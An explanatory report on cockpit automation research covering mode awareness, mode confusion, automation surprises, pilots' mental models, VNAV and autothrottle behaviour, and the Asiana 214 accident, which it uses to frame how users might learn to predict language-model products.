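# Teaching People How Automation Behaves: Cockpit Mode Awareness and Language Models

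## Cockpit modes, mental models and language models: the basic terms

Computers fly modern airliners for most of each trip, and airlines train pilots to understand how those computers behave. Researchers began studying this in the late 1980s, when they found that the automation often surprised experienced crews even though it had not malfunctioned. Many more people now have to predict the behaviour of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Most of the terms for comparing the two come from the cockpit research, and a minor in-flight event illustrates nearly all of them.

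### A descent that does not begin

A Boeing 737-300 is cruising, and the crew have programmed its descent. The aircraft's computers have calculated where the descent should start, a point called the top of descent. The aircraft reaches that point but stays level, and its airspeed drops. Sarter and Woods (1993) describe this case in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, based on what airline pilots told them. No equipment had failed. The pilots had forgotten to turn down an altitude knob, and some of them did not realise that the knob's setting overrode the program.

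They had in effect given the aircraft two different altitudes in two places. One was in the flight-management system (FMS), the computers and controls that store a planned route and steer the aircraft along it. Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for typing in the route and its speeds and altitudes. The data fill many pages, and the screen shows only a little at a time. The other altitude was on the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons that usually sits just below the windscreen. There the pilots dial in single targets (an airspeed, a heading, an altitude, a vertical speed) and choose how the automation will reach them. Sarter and Woods count this panel among the controls of the FMS, so they use the term for more than the computer behind the keyboard.

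Two of the modes on the panel make the aircraft follow the programmed route. Lateral navigation (LNAV) steers it left and right, and vertical navigation (VNAV) manages the climb, the descent and their speeds. With both active, the aircraft can follow a long series of targets without further input, which suits the cruise. When an air traffic controller wants an immediate change of heading, pilots can switch to a simpler mode such as Heading Select, which turns the aircraft to a single heading set on the panel and holds it.

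As a safeguard, VNAV cannot take the aircraft past the altitude set on the panel, in either a climb or a descent. In the 737 example above, the panel was still set to the cruise altitude, so the programmed descent could not begin.

The autothrottle sets engine thrust automatically, though pilots can also move the thrust levers by hand. The mode annunciation is the display that shows what all this equipment is currently set to do. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, it usually runs across the top of each pilot's main flight display and covers the vertical path, the lateral path and thrust. Its labels show both active modes and armed modes, which a pilot has selected in advance and which take over once a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the radio beam that leads down to the runway.

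A flight deck of this kind, with computer screens for instruments and computers largely in control of the flight path, is a glass cockpit.

### Modes, confusion and surprise

A mode is a state of the automation that determines which target it pursues and how. For example, an airliner can hold a chosen airspeed by adjusting thrust, or by keeping thrust fixed and raising or lowering its nose. The panel shows the same airspeed in both cases, but the flight path is very different, so a pilot who reads only the airspeed cannot tell where the aircraft will go.

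Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it is doing and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods define it as the ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of automated systems. Pilots need to anticipate because some mode changes follow from the automation's own rules, without a button press at that moment. For example, when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, a mode that holds altitude replaces the one that was climbing. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance for airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly says that a pilot should be able to "correctly select, interpret, and anticipate" the normal modes. The FAA also considers calling out modes aloud effective, provided that pilots understand the mode and its effect on the flight path. By that standard, a pilot who reads the mode display correctly but cannot say what follows from it does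 not yet have mode awareness.

Mode confusion is the corresponding failure. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) gives a common description, in which the crew believe they are in one mode when they are in another, and so make the wrong requests of the automation or respond to it wrongly. The idea predates the glass cockpit. Early work on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, where one key does different things in different states, as when someone types a password with Caps Lock on. Such a device acts only on the user's input, so a mode error requires a wrong action. An aircraft under automatic control keeps flying without new input, and Sarter and Woods point out that a crew who have lost track of its mode can also err by failing to intervene.

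The missed descent only partly fits the description. The crew could know that VNAV was active and still be wrong about what it would do with the panel set to cruise altitude. In this report, mode confusion therefore also includes misjudging what the active mode does. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer display label would help a crew who had mistaken one mode for another, but might not help a crew who did not know the rule.

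The result is an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its user did not expect, usually without any malfunction. The slides *Understanding Autoflight* reproduce a passage from a 1996 FAA report whose team "frequently heard" about such surprises. Whether an event is a surprise depends on what the user expected, so an engineer could not identify one by inspecting the equipment alone. The same level flight past the top of descent would surprise one crew but not another that knew about the knob.

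What crews say at such moments has become the best-known summary of the field. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of research among Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were on the whole enthusiastic about flying the aircraft, with mixed feelings about what the automation did to their workload and their errors. According to Sarter and Woods, Wiener condensed the results into the three questions that pilots of glass cockpits most commonly ask:

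- What is it doing?
- Why did it do that?
- What will it do next?

Sarter and Woods later added a fourth question, how the crew got into that mode. They quote Wiener's line as a summary and give no figures for how often pilots asked each question, so it is best read as a way of sorting difficulties. They use it that way themselves, putting trouble keeping track of the active targets under the question of what the automation is doing, and a mode change that no pilot commanded under the question of why. Prediction depends on both, since a pilot who can neither follow nor explain the automation's present behaviour has little to base a prediction on.

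### The lasting model and the momentary picture

A pilot needs two kinds of knowledge to answer any of the three questions, and people commonly call both "understanding the automation". *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation on automation confusion by a human-factors specialist at Boeing, distinguishes them. The first is a mental model, a lasting understanding of how the automation behaves, which the pilot builds from training, experience and other pilots' stories and brings to every flight. The second is what Mumaw calls a situation model, a picture of the automation's current state. It goes out of date within seconds, so the pilot renews it throughout the flight by watching the displays.

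In the missed descent, the lasting part is the rule that VNAV will not descend past the panel altitude, and the momentary part is the panel's current setting, 33,000 feet. A pilot who knows only one of these will be surprised in the same way, whichever one it is. Training can teach the rule, but knowing the current setting depends on the pilot's monitoring habits and the design of the display.

The two also depend on each other. Pilots look at the mode annunciation when they expect a change, rather than continuously, and that expectation comes from their mental model. A pilot with a faulty model therefore tends to look at the wrong display or at the wrong time. Sarter and Woods add that the poorer the displays, the more a crew must fill in from memory and from their model of the system. Their survey and simulator studies found weaknesses in pilots' models and in their tracking of the automation's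 state.

A person's mental model of a system may include only functional knowledge, which is how to use the system, or also structural knowledge, which is how it works. In a 737, a pilot with functional knowledge knows to set a lower altitude on the panel before the top of descent. A pilot with structural knowledge also knows that the panel altitude is a protective limit on everything VNAV does. Both pilots will get the aircraft down, but only the second can work out, without ever having seen it, that a programmed climb will also stop at the panel altitude if nobody raises it.

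Sarter and Woods watched pilots in training follow what they call recipes, sequences of inputs that produced the right result without the pilot fully understanding why. Mumaw makes a similar distinction, dividing knowledge of automation into "how", "when" and "why". A pilot who knows only a recipe knows how to get a result, but not when another mode would work better or why the system responds as it does.

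Terms vary in this literature. Sarter and Woods use the "functional structure" of the FMS to mean how it behaves in different flight situations, and they contrast knowing this with being able to recite facts about it. A similar caution applies to structural knowledge, because a pilot does not need the program code or the equations the computer uses to calculate a descent path. The useful part of "how it works" lets a pilot work out what the system will do in a situation the recipe did not foresee. For an autopilot, much of that part consists of rules short enough to state in a sentence.

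### Language models and the products around them

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using learned probabilities. In training, the program estimates the next token at many points in a very large body of text. After each batch of estimates, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, typically many billions of them, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Further training favours answers that people rate highly or that pass a check, such as a correct result in arithmetic. When a user asks a question, the program scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. In the usual method, a token with score *z* receives a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called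 temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the program would draw the first about 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and about 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. The draw is one reason the same question can get different answers, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a different draw early on can lead to a different conclusion. An operator can remove the draw by always taking the most probable token, though small rounding differences on the servers may still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Rephrasing the question also changes the scores.

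Most people use language models only through a language-model product, which combines one or more models with instructions, tools, filters and settings. The company that runs the product usually places standing instructions ahead of the user's words, and the user does not normally see them. The input also includes earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, stored notes about the user. Tools let the product search the web or run a calculation and add the result to the text from which the model continues. Filters may block a question or an answer. Settings can determine how much intermediate text the model generates before it answers, and some products pass a request to one of several models. An update is any change to the model, instructions or surrounding software that alters how the product behaves. Two people who type the same sentence on the same day may therefore be sending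 different inputs to different models, so their answers can differ for reasons other than random sampling.

Engineers wrote the 737's rule about the panel altitude, an instructor can state it in a sentence, and a pilot who has learned it can predict every descent to which it applies for as long as the software stays the same. Language models are harder to teach mainly because nobody wrote comparable rules for when they will answer correctly. Their behaviour came out of training, and their developers have no complete list of the questions they will get wrong. A user who understands the account of tokens and probabilities above has some structural knowledge and can predict from it that answers will vary, but it gives very little help in telling whether a particular answer about tax law or a drug dose is correct.

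Users may still be able to learn something more modest, such as failure patterns, which are descriptions of the kinds of task on which a given model errs unusually often, or which settings and parts of a product change its behaviour in regular ways. Whether either kind of knowledge would help users the way a good mental model helps a pilot is an empirical question. What would a user have to learn to predict such a system, and can it be taught?

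## How a mode-based autopilot surprises the crew that set it

An autopilot follows fixed rules, but it still surprises the pilots who set it. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. They concluded that crews usually notice a problem from what the aircraft does rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft flies through an altitude where the pilots expected it to level off, and they look for the reason only afterward. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, the pilots had a gap in their understanding of it, and the displays gave weak feedback.

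*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examines 234 such events, drawn from the 2012 reports by airline crews to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of self-reported incidents. In 149 cases, the aircraft's speed or path had changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. Only ten crews said the surprise was an unexpected mode change, though a mode change may well have caused many of the 149. More than half of the events happened during arrival and approach. Where the researchers could identify a trigger, it was a pilot's action in 66% of cases, and about half of those pilots were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction. In another 24%, the automation or another aircraft system apparently triggered the event. Because pilots choose what to report, these figures cannot show how often surprises happen per flight.

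### Mode changes that no pilot commands

Before the aircraft reaches its selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climb mode to a capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off. Pilots see this change on almost every flight, but a mode change at a protection limit is much rarer and harder to foresee.

Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe one such surprise on the Airbus A320. In vertical-speed mode, the autopilot holds a rate of climb or descent the pilot has chosen, while the autothrust tries to hold a chosen airspeed. The rate has priority, so in a steep descent the aircraft may gain speed even with the engines at idle. If it reaches the maximum speed for its current configuration, the autopilot drops the chosen rate and switches to an "open" mode, which gives priority to airspeed and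 takes the aircraft toward the altitude selected on the panel. That altitude is normally below a descending aircraft, so the aircraft slows and continues its descent.

The problem arose when crews had to descend steeply late in an approach. Airbus recommended using vertical-speed mode for this, with the panel set to the altitude the aircraft would climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. If the crew then extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed dropped below the actual speed and the autopilot switched to an open mode. Because the aircraft was already below the selected altitude, it began to climb.

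A pilot extending the flaps could have predicted this only by connecting the lower speed limit, the current airspeed, the active mode and the unusual altitude setting. Crow and colleagues report that it happened several times in airline service. Airbus later offered a version that stays in vertical-speed mode and reduces the rate of descent instead.

### One button, several behaviours

Sherry, Feary and colleagues (2001), in *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function*, listed everything that a representative NASA research version of VNAV can do. In climb and cruise, its behaviour is easy to predict. In descent and approach, the same button can start any of six behaviours:

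- descending along the optimum path that the computer has calculated
- returning to that path after a late start
- converging on it after an early start
- flying level at an altitude limit
- descending in a way that protects airspeed
- descending in a holding pattern until the pilot ends it

Which VNAV behavior the pilot gets depends mainly on where the aircraft is relative to the calculated path. VNAV can also switch behaviors without further input. For example, when the aircraft exceeds the speed the path requires, typically by 20 knots, VNAV stops following the path and controls airspeed instead. The displays generally do not show that threshold. Sherry and colleagues also cite an analysis of VNAV software that found 16 possible altitude targets and 26 possible speed targets. Pilots generally know only the few that occur often.

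The mode annunciation does not resolve the ambiguity, because several behaviours share a label. The label for idle thrust, with the nose controlling airspeed, can appear whether the aircraft is returning to the path from above or converging on it from below. The difference matters when a controller asks for a faster descent. A pilot may extend the airbrakes, which steepens the descent in some modes. But when VNAV is tracking the path, the rate of descent stays the same, and the aircraft only loses speed or adds thrust to compensate for the drag.

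*Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) describes irregularities in the Boeing 737's automation. The plane's level-change mode climbs or descends to a new altitude while controlling airspeed by pitching the nose up or down. The mode display never shows the words "level change," so pilots have to infer the mode from the thrust and speed labels. When VNAV levels off at an altitude set on the panel, the display shows the altitude-hold label, and only the thrust label indicates that VNAV is still engaged.

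A control can be as ambiguous as a label. During take-off in a 737-300, pulling the thrust levers back to idle above 64 knots disconnects the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle stays connected and pushes the levers forward again if the pilot lets go.

Sherry and colleagues wanted each control to produce one behaviour and each behaviour to have its own display. They proposed a separate button for following the descent path, or a label on the VNAV button that would change to show what pressing it would do. In a survey they cite of 203 pilots at one US airline, 73% used VNAV in the climb, 20% in the descent and 5% in the approach. The researchers attribute this drop mainly to air traffic control rather than to VNAV's design, because controllers' short-notice instructions do not fit a programmed descent.

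### Hidden targets and armed modes

Some surprises occur when the pilot is right about the mode but can't see the target or a condition. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, give the example of a late runway change. The pilot enters the new runway correctly, yet the aircraft continues on its old heading. Because the flight-management computer stores approach procedures by runway, the change can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the autopilot holds the last valid heading when it reaches the gap. The problem does not arise if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share. The same action therefore works on one day and fails on another because of data inside the computer.

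An altitude threshold can also be hidden from the crew. After take-off, a pilot engages the autopilot and presses Heading Select to turn away from high ground. The aircraft continues straight ahead because, below a certain altitude, the autopilot keeps to the take-off track. On most aircraft, the display does not show that altitude and the crew cannot change it.

Timing also matters with armed modes. With the localizer mode armed, for example, the aircraft holds its present heading until it reaches the radio beam to the runway. If it meets the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle, it flies through the beam and has to come back from the other side. Mauro and colleagues suggest that pilots find this fairly easy to understand because an aircraft flown by hand would overshoot for the same reason.

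An input can also cancel an armed mode. On a NASA research autopilot that Sherry and colleagues discuss, turning the vertical-speed wheel when the aircraft was well away from the selected altitude sent it towards that altitude and armed the capture. When the aircraft was close to the selected altitude, the same action disarmed the capture and sent the aircraft away.

### When a simpler model is good enough

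No pilot can remember every condition in the software, so a usable mental model has to leave things out. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, offer a way to decide what it can safely leave out. They treat the autopilot as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A rule has the form "if this event happens in state 1 and condition C is true, go to state 2". The pilot's model is a smaller set of states and rules, in which one state may stand for several of the autopilot's states.

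The smaller machine is adequate if it never predicts a different next state from the one that occurs, at the level of detail the pilot's task requires. In symbols, let *δ*(*s*, *e*) be the state that follows when event *e* happens in machine state *s*, and let *π*(*s*) be the state in the pilot's model that stands for *s*. If *δ′* gives the next state in the pilot's model, the test for every reachable *s* and every *e* is:

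*π*(*δ*(*s*, *e*)) = *δ′*(*π*(*s*), *e*)

If a pilot treats two machine states as one, the same event must lead from both to states that the pilot also treats as one. Even a pilot who knows that condition C matters needs the display to show whether it is true.

A simplified autopilot has four modes: vertical speed, level change, altitude capture and altitude hold. In vertical-speed mode, the pilot selects a climb of 2,500 feet per minute at an airspeed of 250 knots, but full climb thrust can sustain only 1,500 feet per minute at that speed. The autopilot holds the selected rate, so the aircraft slows down. Its deceleration is *g* times the 1,000-foot-per-minute shortfall, divided by the airspeed, or about 0.75 knots per second at 250 knots. If the minimum speed is 210 knots and the available power stays constant, the aircraft reaches it in about 50 seconds.

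The autopilot then reverts to level change. It lowers the nose to recover the selected airspeed, and the climb rate falls well below 2,500 feet per minute. If a controller has asked the crew to cross a point at a certain altitude, the aircraft may arrive too low.

Suppose the pilot's model has only two states, "climbing at my selected rate" and "levelling off". A larger model adds a third, "climbing at my selected airspeed".

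| Event | Autopilot's next mode | Two-state prediction | Three-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed falls to the minimum in vertical speed | Level change | Still climbing at the selected rate (wrong) | Climbing at the selected airspeed |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude in vertical speed | Altitude capture | Levelling off | Levelling off |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude in level change | Altitude capture | Levelling off | Levelling off |
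| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude in capture | Altitude hold | Levelling off | Levelling off |

The two-state model fails on one row. The three-state model passes, even though it treats capture and hold as a single state. Whether a model is adequate depends on the pilot's task, even on the same aircraft. If the pilot needs to know whether the aircraft is holding a rate, holding an airspeed or levelling off, the model must have at least three states, one for each answer. Two states ("climbing" and "levelling off") would be enough for a pilot who needs to know only whether the climb will stop at the selected altitude.

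The three-state model works only as long as the pilot leaves the controls alone. Degani and Heymann analyse how a real autopilot responded when the pilot selected a new altitude during the capture. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet and the capture begins at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to go back down. If they select 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and captures that altitude, but if they select 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing with no altitude to stop at. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which the capture began.

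One crew reported such a case to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when a controller cleared them down to 24,000, and the first officer selected the new altitude. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. It had reached 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor the airline's training mentioned the rule. Teaching it would not have been enough, because the altitude at which a capture begins varies from climb to climb and the display does not record it. They conclude that only a change to the display or the autopilot could solve the problem. That seems right for exact prediction, but training could still have taught pilots to distrust any new altitude selected during a capture and to watch what the aircraft does next.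 They could not have predicted what the aircraft would do, but they would have been much more likely to catch the deviation early.

Engineers can run tests of this kind by computer. Crow and colleagues described the relevant part of the A320's logic with six variables and about ten rules, then had a program try every possible sequence of events, and it found the unwanted climb. When they added a pilot's mental model that lacked the rare transition, the program found that the model and the autopilot diverged at the same point. They already knew about the incidents, so they were reconstructing the problem rather than predicting it.

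The thesis *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* gives three algorithms for generating the smallest model that still allows a user full control. Some systems have no such model. Researchers have also used formal models to study accidents, including the 737 MAX accidents that Barshi, Degani and colleagues examined in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*.

### How routine flying simplifies a pilot's model

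A pilot who learned the three-state model may not keep it. Crow and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Javaux, assume that training and experience leave pilots with simplified models that omit transitions they rarely encounter. *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (Javaux, 2002) ties users' knowledge of a system to implicit learning, which comes from repeated use without deliberate study.

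The climb shows why this could happen. Suppose airspeed falls to the minimum in one vertical-speed climb out of a thousand. The two-state model predicts the other 999 correctly, so a pilot who stops checking the speed condition has no problem on any of them. The pilot may learn little even from the exception, because the two-state model becomes correct again once the aircraft nears its selected altitude, as the table shows. A crew that was not watching the climb rate might never know that the mode had changed. More flying hours could therefore make a pilot more confident in an incomplete model.

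Javaux's 1998 paper also considers the effect of design. He measures a task's difficulty by the mental steps, memory and attention it requires. A rule with an exception is harder to follow because it needs an extra check every time. In a rejected take-off on the 737, for example, the pilot has to recall two procedures and compare the current speed with 64 knots before acting. He reports that predictions based on this approach agreed strongly with the errors seen in airline operations.

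Pilots can safely forget some of the conditions for mode transitions. In a study for Airbus that Crow and colleagues describe, Javaux asked seven instructors and test pilots how dangerous it would be for a pilot not to know each condition behind 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. They scored each condition from 1 to 4, and he proposed leaving out those with an average below 2.5. For engaging both autopilots together, his cutoff removed the limits on pitch and bank but kept the airspeed limits and the requirement that an approach mode be armed or active.

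The experts agreed on some transitions and differed widely on others. They relied on incidents they could remember, and Crow and colleagues note that this approach had missed the A320's unexpected climb. Expert judgement may therefore share a weakness with the pilots' own models, since both depend on what people have encountered.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, in 2014. No malfunction of the aircraft explains the crash, and the events leading to it included two mode changes that the pilot flying did not intend.

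The crew were making a visual approach and, according to the NTSB, were well above the normal three-degree descent path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, the 777's equivalent of the level-change mode described above. That mode flies the aircraft towards the altitude set on the panel. SKYbrary's entry on the accident, *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, gives that altitude as 3,000 feet, set in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 2,000 feet, so the autopilot began a climb and the autothrottle changed from controlling speed to setting thrust.

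The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb but also put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. He then lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended faster. The autothrottle would not add power when the aircraft became too slow.

SKYbrary reports that the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring him and the observer in the cockpit all failed to notice the change to HOLD. The trade publication AIN, in *Asiana 214*, says the monitoring pilot probably missed the earlier selection of flight level change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough for the next flap setting. The crew also missed a chance to restore speed control. Asiana's procedure for a visual approach required them to switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time before switching one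 back on. According to AIN, switching both off together would have reset the autothrottle.

The pilot had expected flight level change to take the aircraft down. He also seems to have expected the autothrottle to keep controlling speed, since the NTSB's statement of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, calls his deactivation of automatic speed control "unintended". A mental model in which the autothrottle is either on or off would produce that mistake, because it omits a third state, in which the autothrottle is on but not controlling speed. The smallest adequate model includes all three. Unlike in the altitude capture that Degani and Heymann analysed, where the display lacked the information the pilots needed, the mode here had a name and the display could show it. But knowing the rule would have helped only if someone had also noticed the change.

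The NTSB put most of the responsibility on the crew. Its probable cause also included their management of the descent, their inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. But the first contributing factor on its list, which airliners.gr reproduces, was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The NTSB said this made a mode error more likely. It treated the design's complexity as part of the problem, although the fault it stated was in how the two companies explained the design. The other factors, which RecallCheck's *Boeing 777-200ER* lists, were poor communication about the automation, inadequate training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor and fatigue.

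Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). The investigators saw remedies besides better knowledge of the automation. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a staff presentation, noted that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible and that its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. It described the pilot flying as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, and argued that more manual flying would help pilots cope with changes during an approach. The NTSB (2014) issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing.

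## What experienced pilots turned out not to know

An accident such as Asiana 214 shows what one crew misunderstood, but not how many other pilots share the misunderstanding. Researchers have tried to measure that since the 1980s, first by asking pilots and then by testing them in simulators.

### What pilots reported

Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987, and Sarter and Woods reprint the results. Among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. So at least a third of these pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them but did not agree that there were modes and features they didn't understand.

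Sarter and Woods put the same statements to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe as many surprises as they could. The 135 pilots who replied had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. About two-thirds said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Of the 104 pilots with no glass-cockpit experience before the 737-300, 54% reported this lack of understanding, compared with only two of the 19 who had such experience.

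The descriptions are more useful than the ratings. Apart from 54 reports of trouble entering data, many of which involved differences between software versions, the main categories were:

| What pilots described | Reports |
|---|---|
| VNAV's calculations and logic | 38 |
| Mode changes that no pilot commanded | 28 |
| Features they rarely used | 14 |
| Steering guidance that seemed wrong or abrupt | 11 |
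| Losing track of the active targets | 10 |
| Too many ways to do the same task | 10 |
| Values that did not carry over from one computer page to another | 9 |
| VNAV's speed-controlled descent | 8 |
| An approach mode that would not disengage | 6 |
| The effects of partial failures | 3 |

In 25 of the 38 reports about VNAV's logic, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to stay on it. Nine more reports were about descents that did not begin. In one, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew left the old cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past its top of descent, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the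 calculated path. That triggered an air traffic control alert, and the airspeed rose to the maximum limit.

Boeing researchers later found that some pilots held a false belief that would produce surprises of this kind. These pilots thought the vertical navigation modes always took their altitude targets from the programmed flight plan (quoted in AeroSafety World, 2008). A pilot who believes that has no reason to check the altitude on the panel before a descent.

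Only 15% of the pilots replied to the 737-300 survey, and those with a surprise to describe may have been the most likely to reply. The counts therefore show which parts of the automation caused trouble, but not how often they did. Pilots also can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't noticed, which limits any survey.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. Nearly all the pilots' trouble with basics such as entering data or finding a page came in the early sessions. In the later ones, their errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together, such as when LNAV would capture a route or which VNAV target applied. The line pilots had described these same difficulties, so experience after training had evidently not removed them all.

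Pilots in both groups also tended to treat the mode control panel and the flight-management computer as separate systems. When programming the computer became too complicated, they "escaped" to the panel. This works as a way of coping, but it lets pilots avoid the parts of the system they understand least.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

To find gaps in their knowledge that pilots had not noticed, Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight around the problems from the survey and the training sessions. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time. Fourteen had line experience on the 737-300 and an average of 1,011 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were just finishing their training on that aircraft. The flight went from Los Angeles to San Francisco and took about an hour. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller.

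Some of the test events happened in the simulator. The instructor and an observer asked about others during quiet parts of the flight. For example, they asked what the aircraft would do if the autothrottle failed during the current descent. The pilots answered with the displays in front of them and a real task under way, which is a fairer test than a written exam.

Routine work went well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an approach or entering an altitude restriction. But more than 70% showed deficiencies on each of seven other probes:

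| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out a necessary step |
| Predicting the mode labels during take-off | 5 of 20 named both of the main ones |
| Saying when the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Leaving the approach mode once the aircraft is on both radio beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
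| Explaining how VNAV controls speed in its two types of descent | 9 of 20 knew for the path type, 8 for the speed type |
| Saying where each type of descent ends | 12 of 20 knew for the path type, 9 for the speed type |
| Explaining the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path | 54% were right for a loss above 1,500 feet, 15% for one below |

The percentages in the last row correspond to whole numbers of pilots out of 13, not 20, so some participants probably did not answer those questions.

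Some of the seven gaps are more serious than others. A pilot can land safely without knowing the exact altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available, but knowing how to leave the approach mode matters more, because a controller may order an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft. The ways to leave it are to press the go-around buttons, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune a navigation radio. Six pilots thought they could press the approach button again, and five thought they could choose another vertical mode, but neither works at that point. One crew in the survey had learned this in flight, when a controller told them to stop their descent and turn 90 degrees left. They tried altitude hold and then Heading Select, but neither would engage, so they eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems.

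### Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots

The most revealing probe concerned the autothrottle rule described earlier, which changes at 64 knots. A normal take-off in the 737-300 goes through three stages:

1. The pilot moves the thrust levers part of the way forward and presses the take-off buttons.
2. The autothrottle pushes the levers on to take-off thrust and keeps control of them. The mode display shows N1, the engine-speed measure that the autothrottle is using as its target.
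3. At 64 knots, the autothrottle stops driving the levers. The display changes to THR HOLD, and from then on the pilot can reposition them by hand.

At 40 knots the aircraft is still in the second stage, so levers pulled back to idle will move forward again unless the pilot holds them or disconnects the autothrottle. The correct procedure is to disconnect it.

Just before take-off clearance, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull back the levers, select reverse thrust and brake by hand. When asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three of them realised they had left it out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". Only four pilots had included disconnecting the autothrottle from the start, and one of those did so because he thought it was standard procedure,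 without knowing what would happen otherwise.

The researchers counted 13 of the 20 pilots who did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off. Three more understood it but failed to apply it, one knew the right procedure but not the reason for it, and three knew both.

The pilots described a procedure without carrying it out. In a real aircraft, a pilot whose hand was still on the levers would probably feel them move, and some participants argued that they could simply hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to do so. The sample was also small, consisting of 20 volunteers. Even if they had been randomly selected from 737-300 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the share omitting the step would run from about 56% to 94%. The study is good evidence that the gap was common, but it gives only a rough idea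 of how common.

### Knowledge that pilots had but did not use

The three pilots who remembered the disconnection only when prompted had what psychologists call inert knowledge, which a person can state when asked but does not use when a situation calls for it. Sarter and Woods had seen the same thing in the training sessions, where a pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during take-off and climb but had difficulty applying that to an abandoned take-off.

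Inert knowledge would be hard to find with an ordinary test. A pilot who is asked "What does the autothrottle do below 64 knots?" can tell from the question which fact matters, but in the cockpit has to recognise that without help. The researchers' follow-up question had some of the same weakness because they named the missing step in it. A pilot might have agreed that the step was necessary without having known the rule, so three is probably an upper estimate for this probe.

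Some participants had also been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said after the flight. The problems in the simulator were more numerous and more severe than the surveys had suggested, so Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots tend to overestimate how well they understand the FMS. The comparison is loose, since the surveys and the simulator study involved different pilots and the questionnaires collected general impressions. But overconfidence would not be surprising, because routine flying seldom exposes gaps in a pilot's understanding.

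### What line experience taught

Because six of the participants had not yet flown the 737-300 on the line, the study also offers a rough comparison between new and experienced pilots. The two groups differed substantially on three of the knowledge tasks:

- None of the 14 experienced pilots had trouble programming an unplanned descent to avoid traffic, while five of the six new pilots could not describe how to do it.
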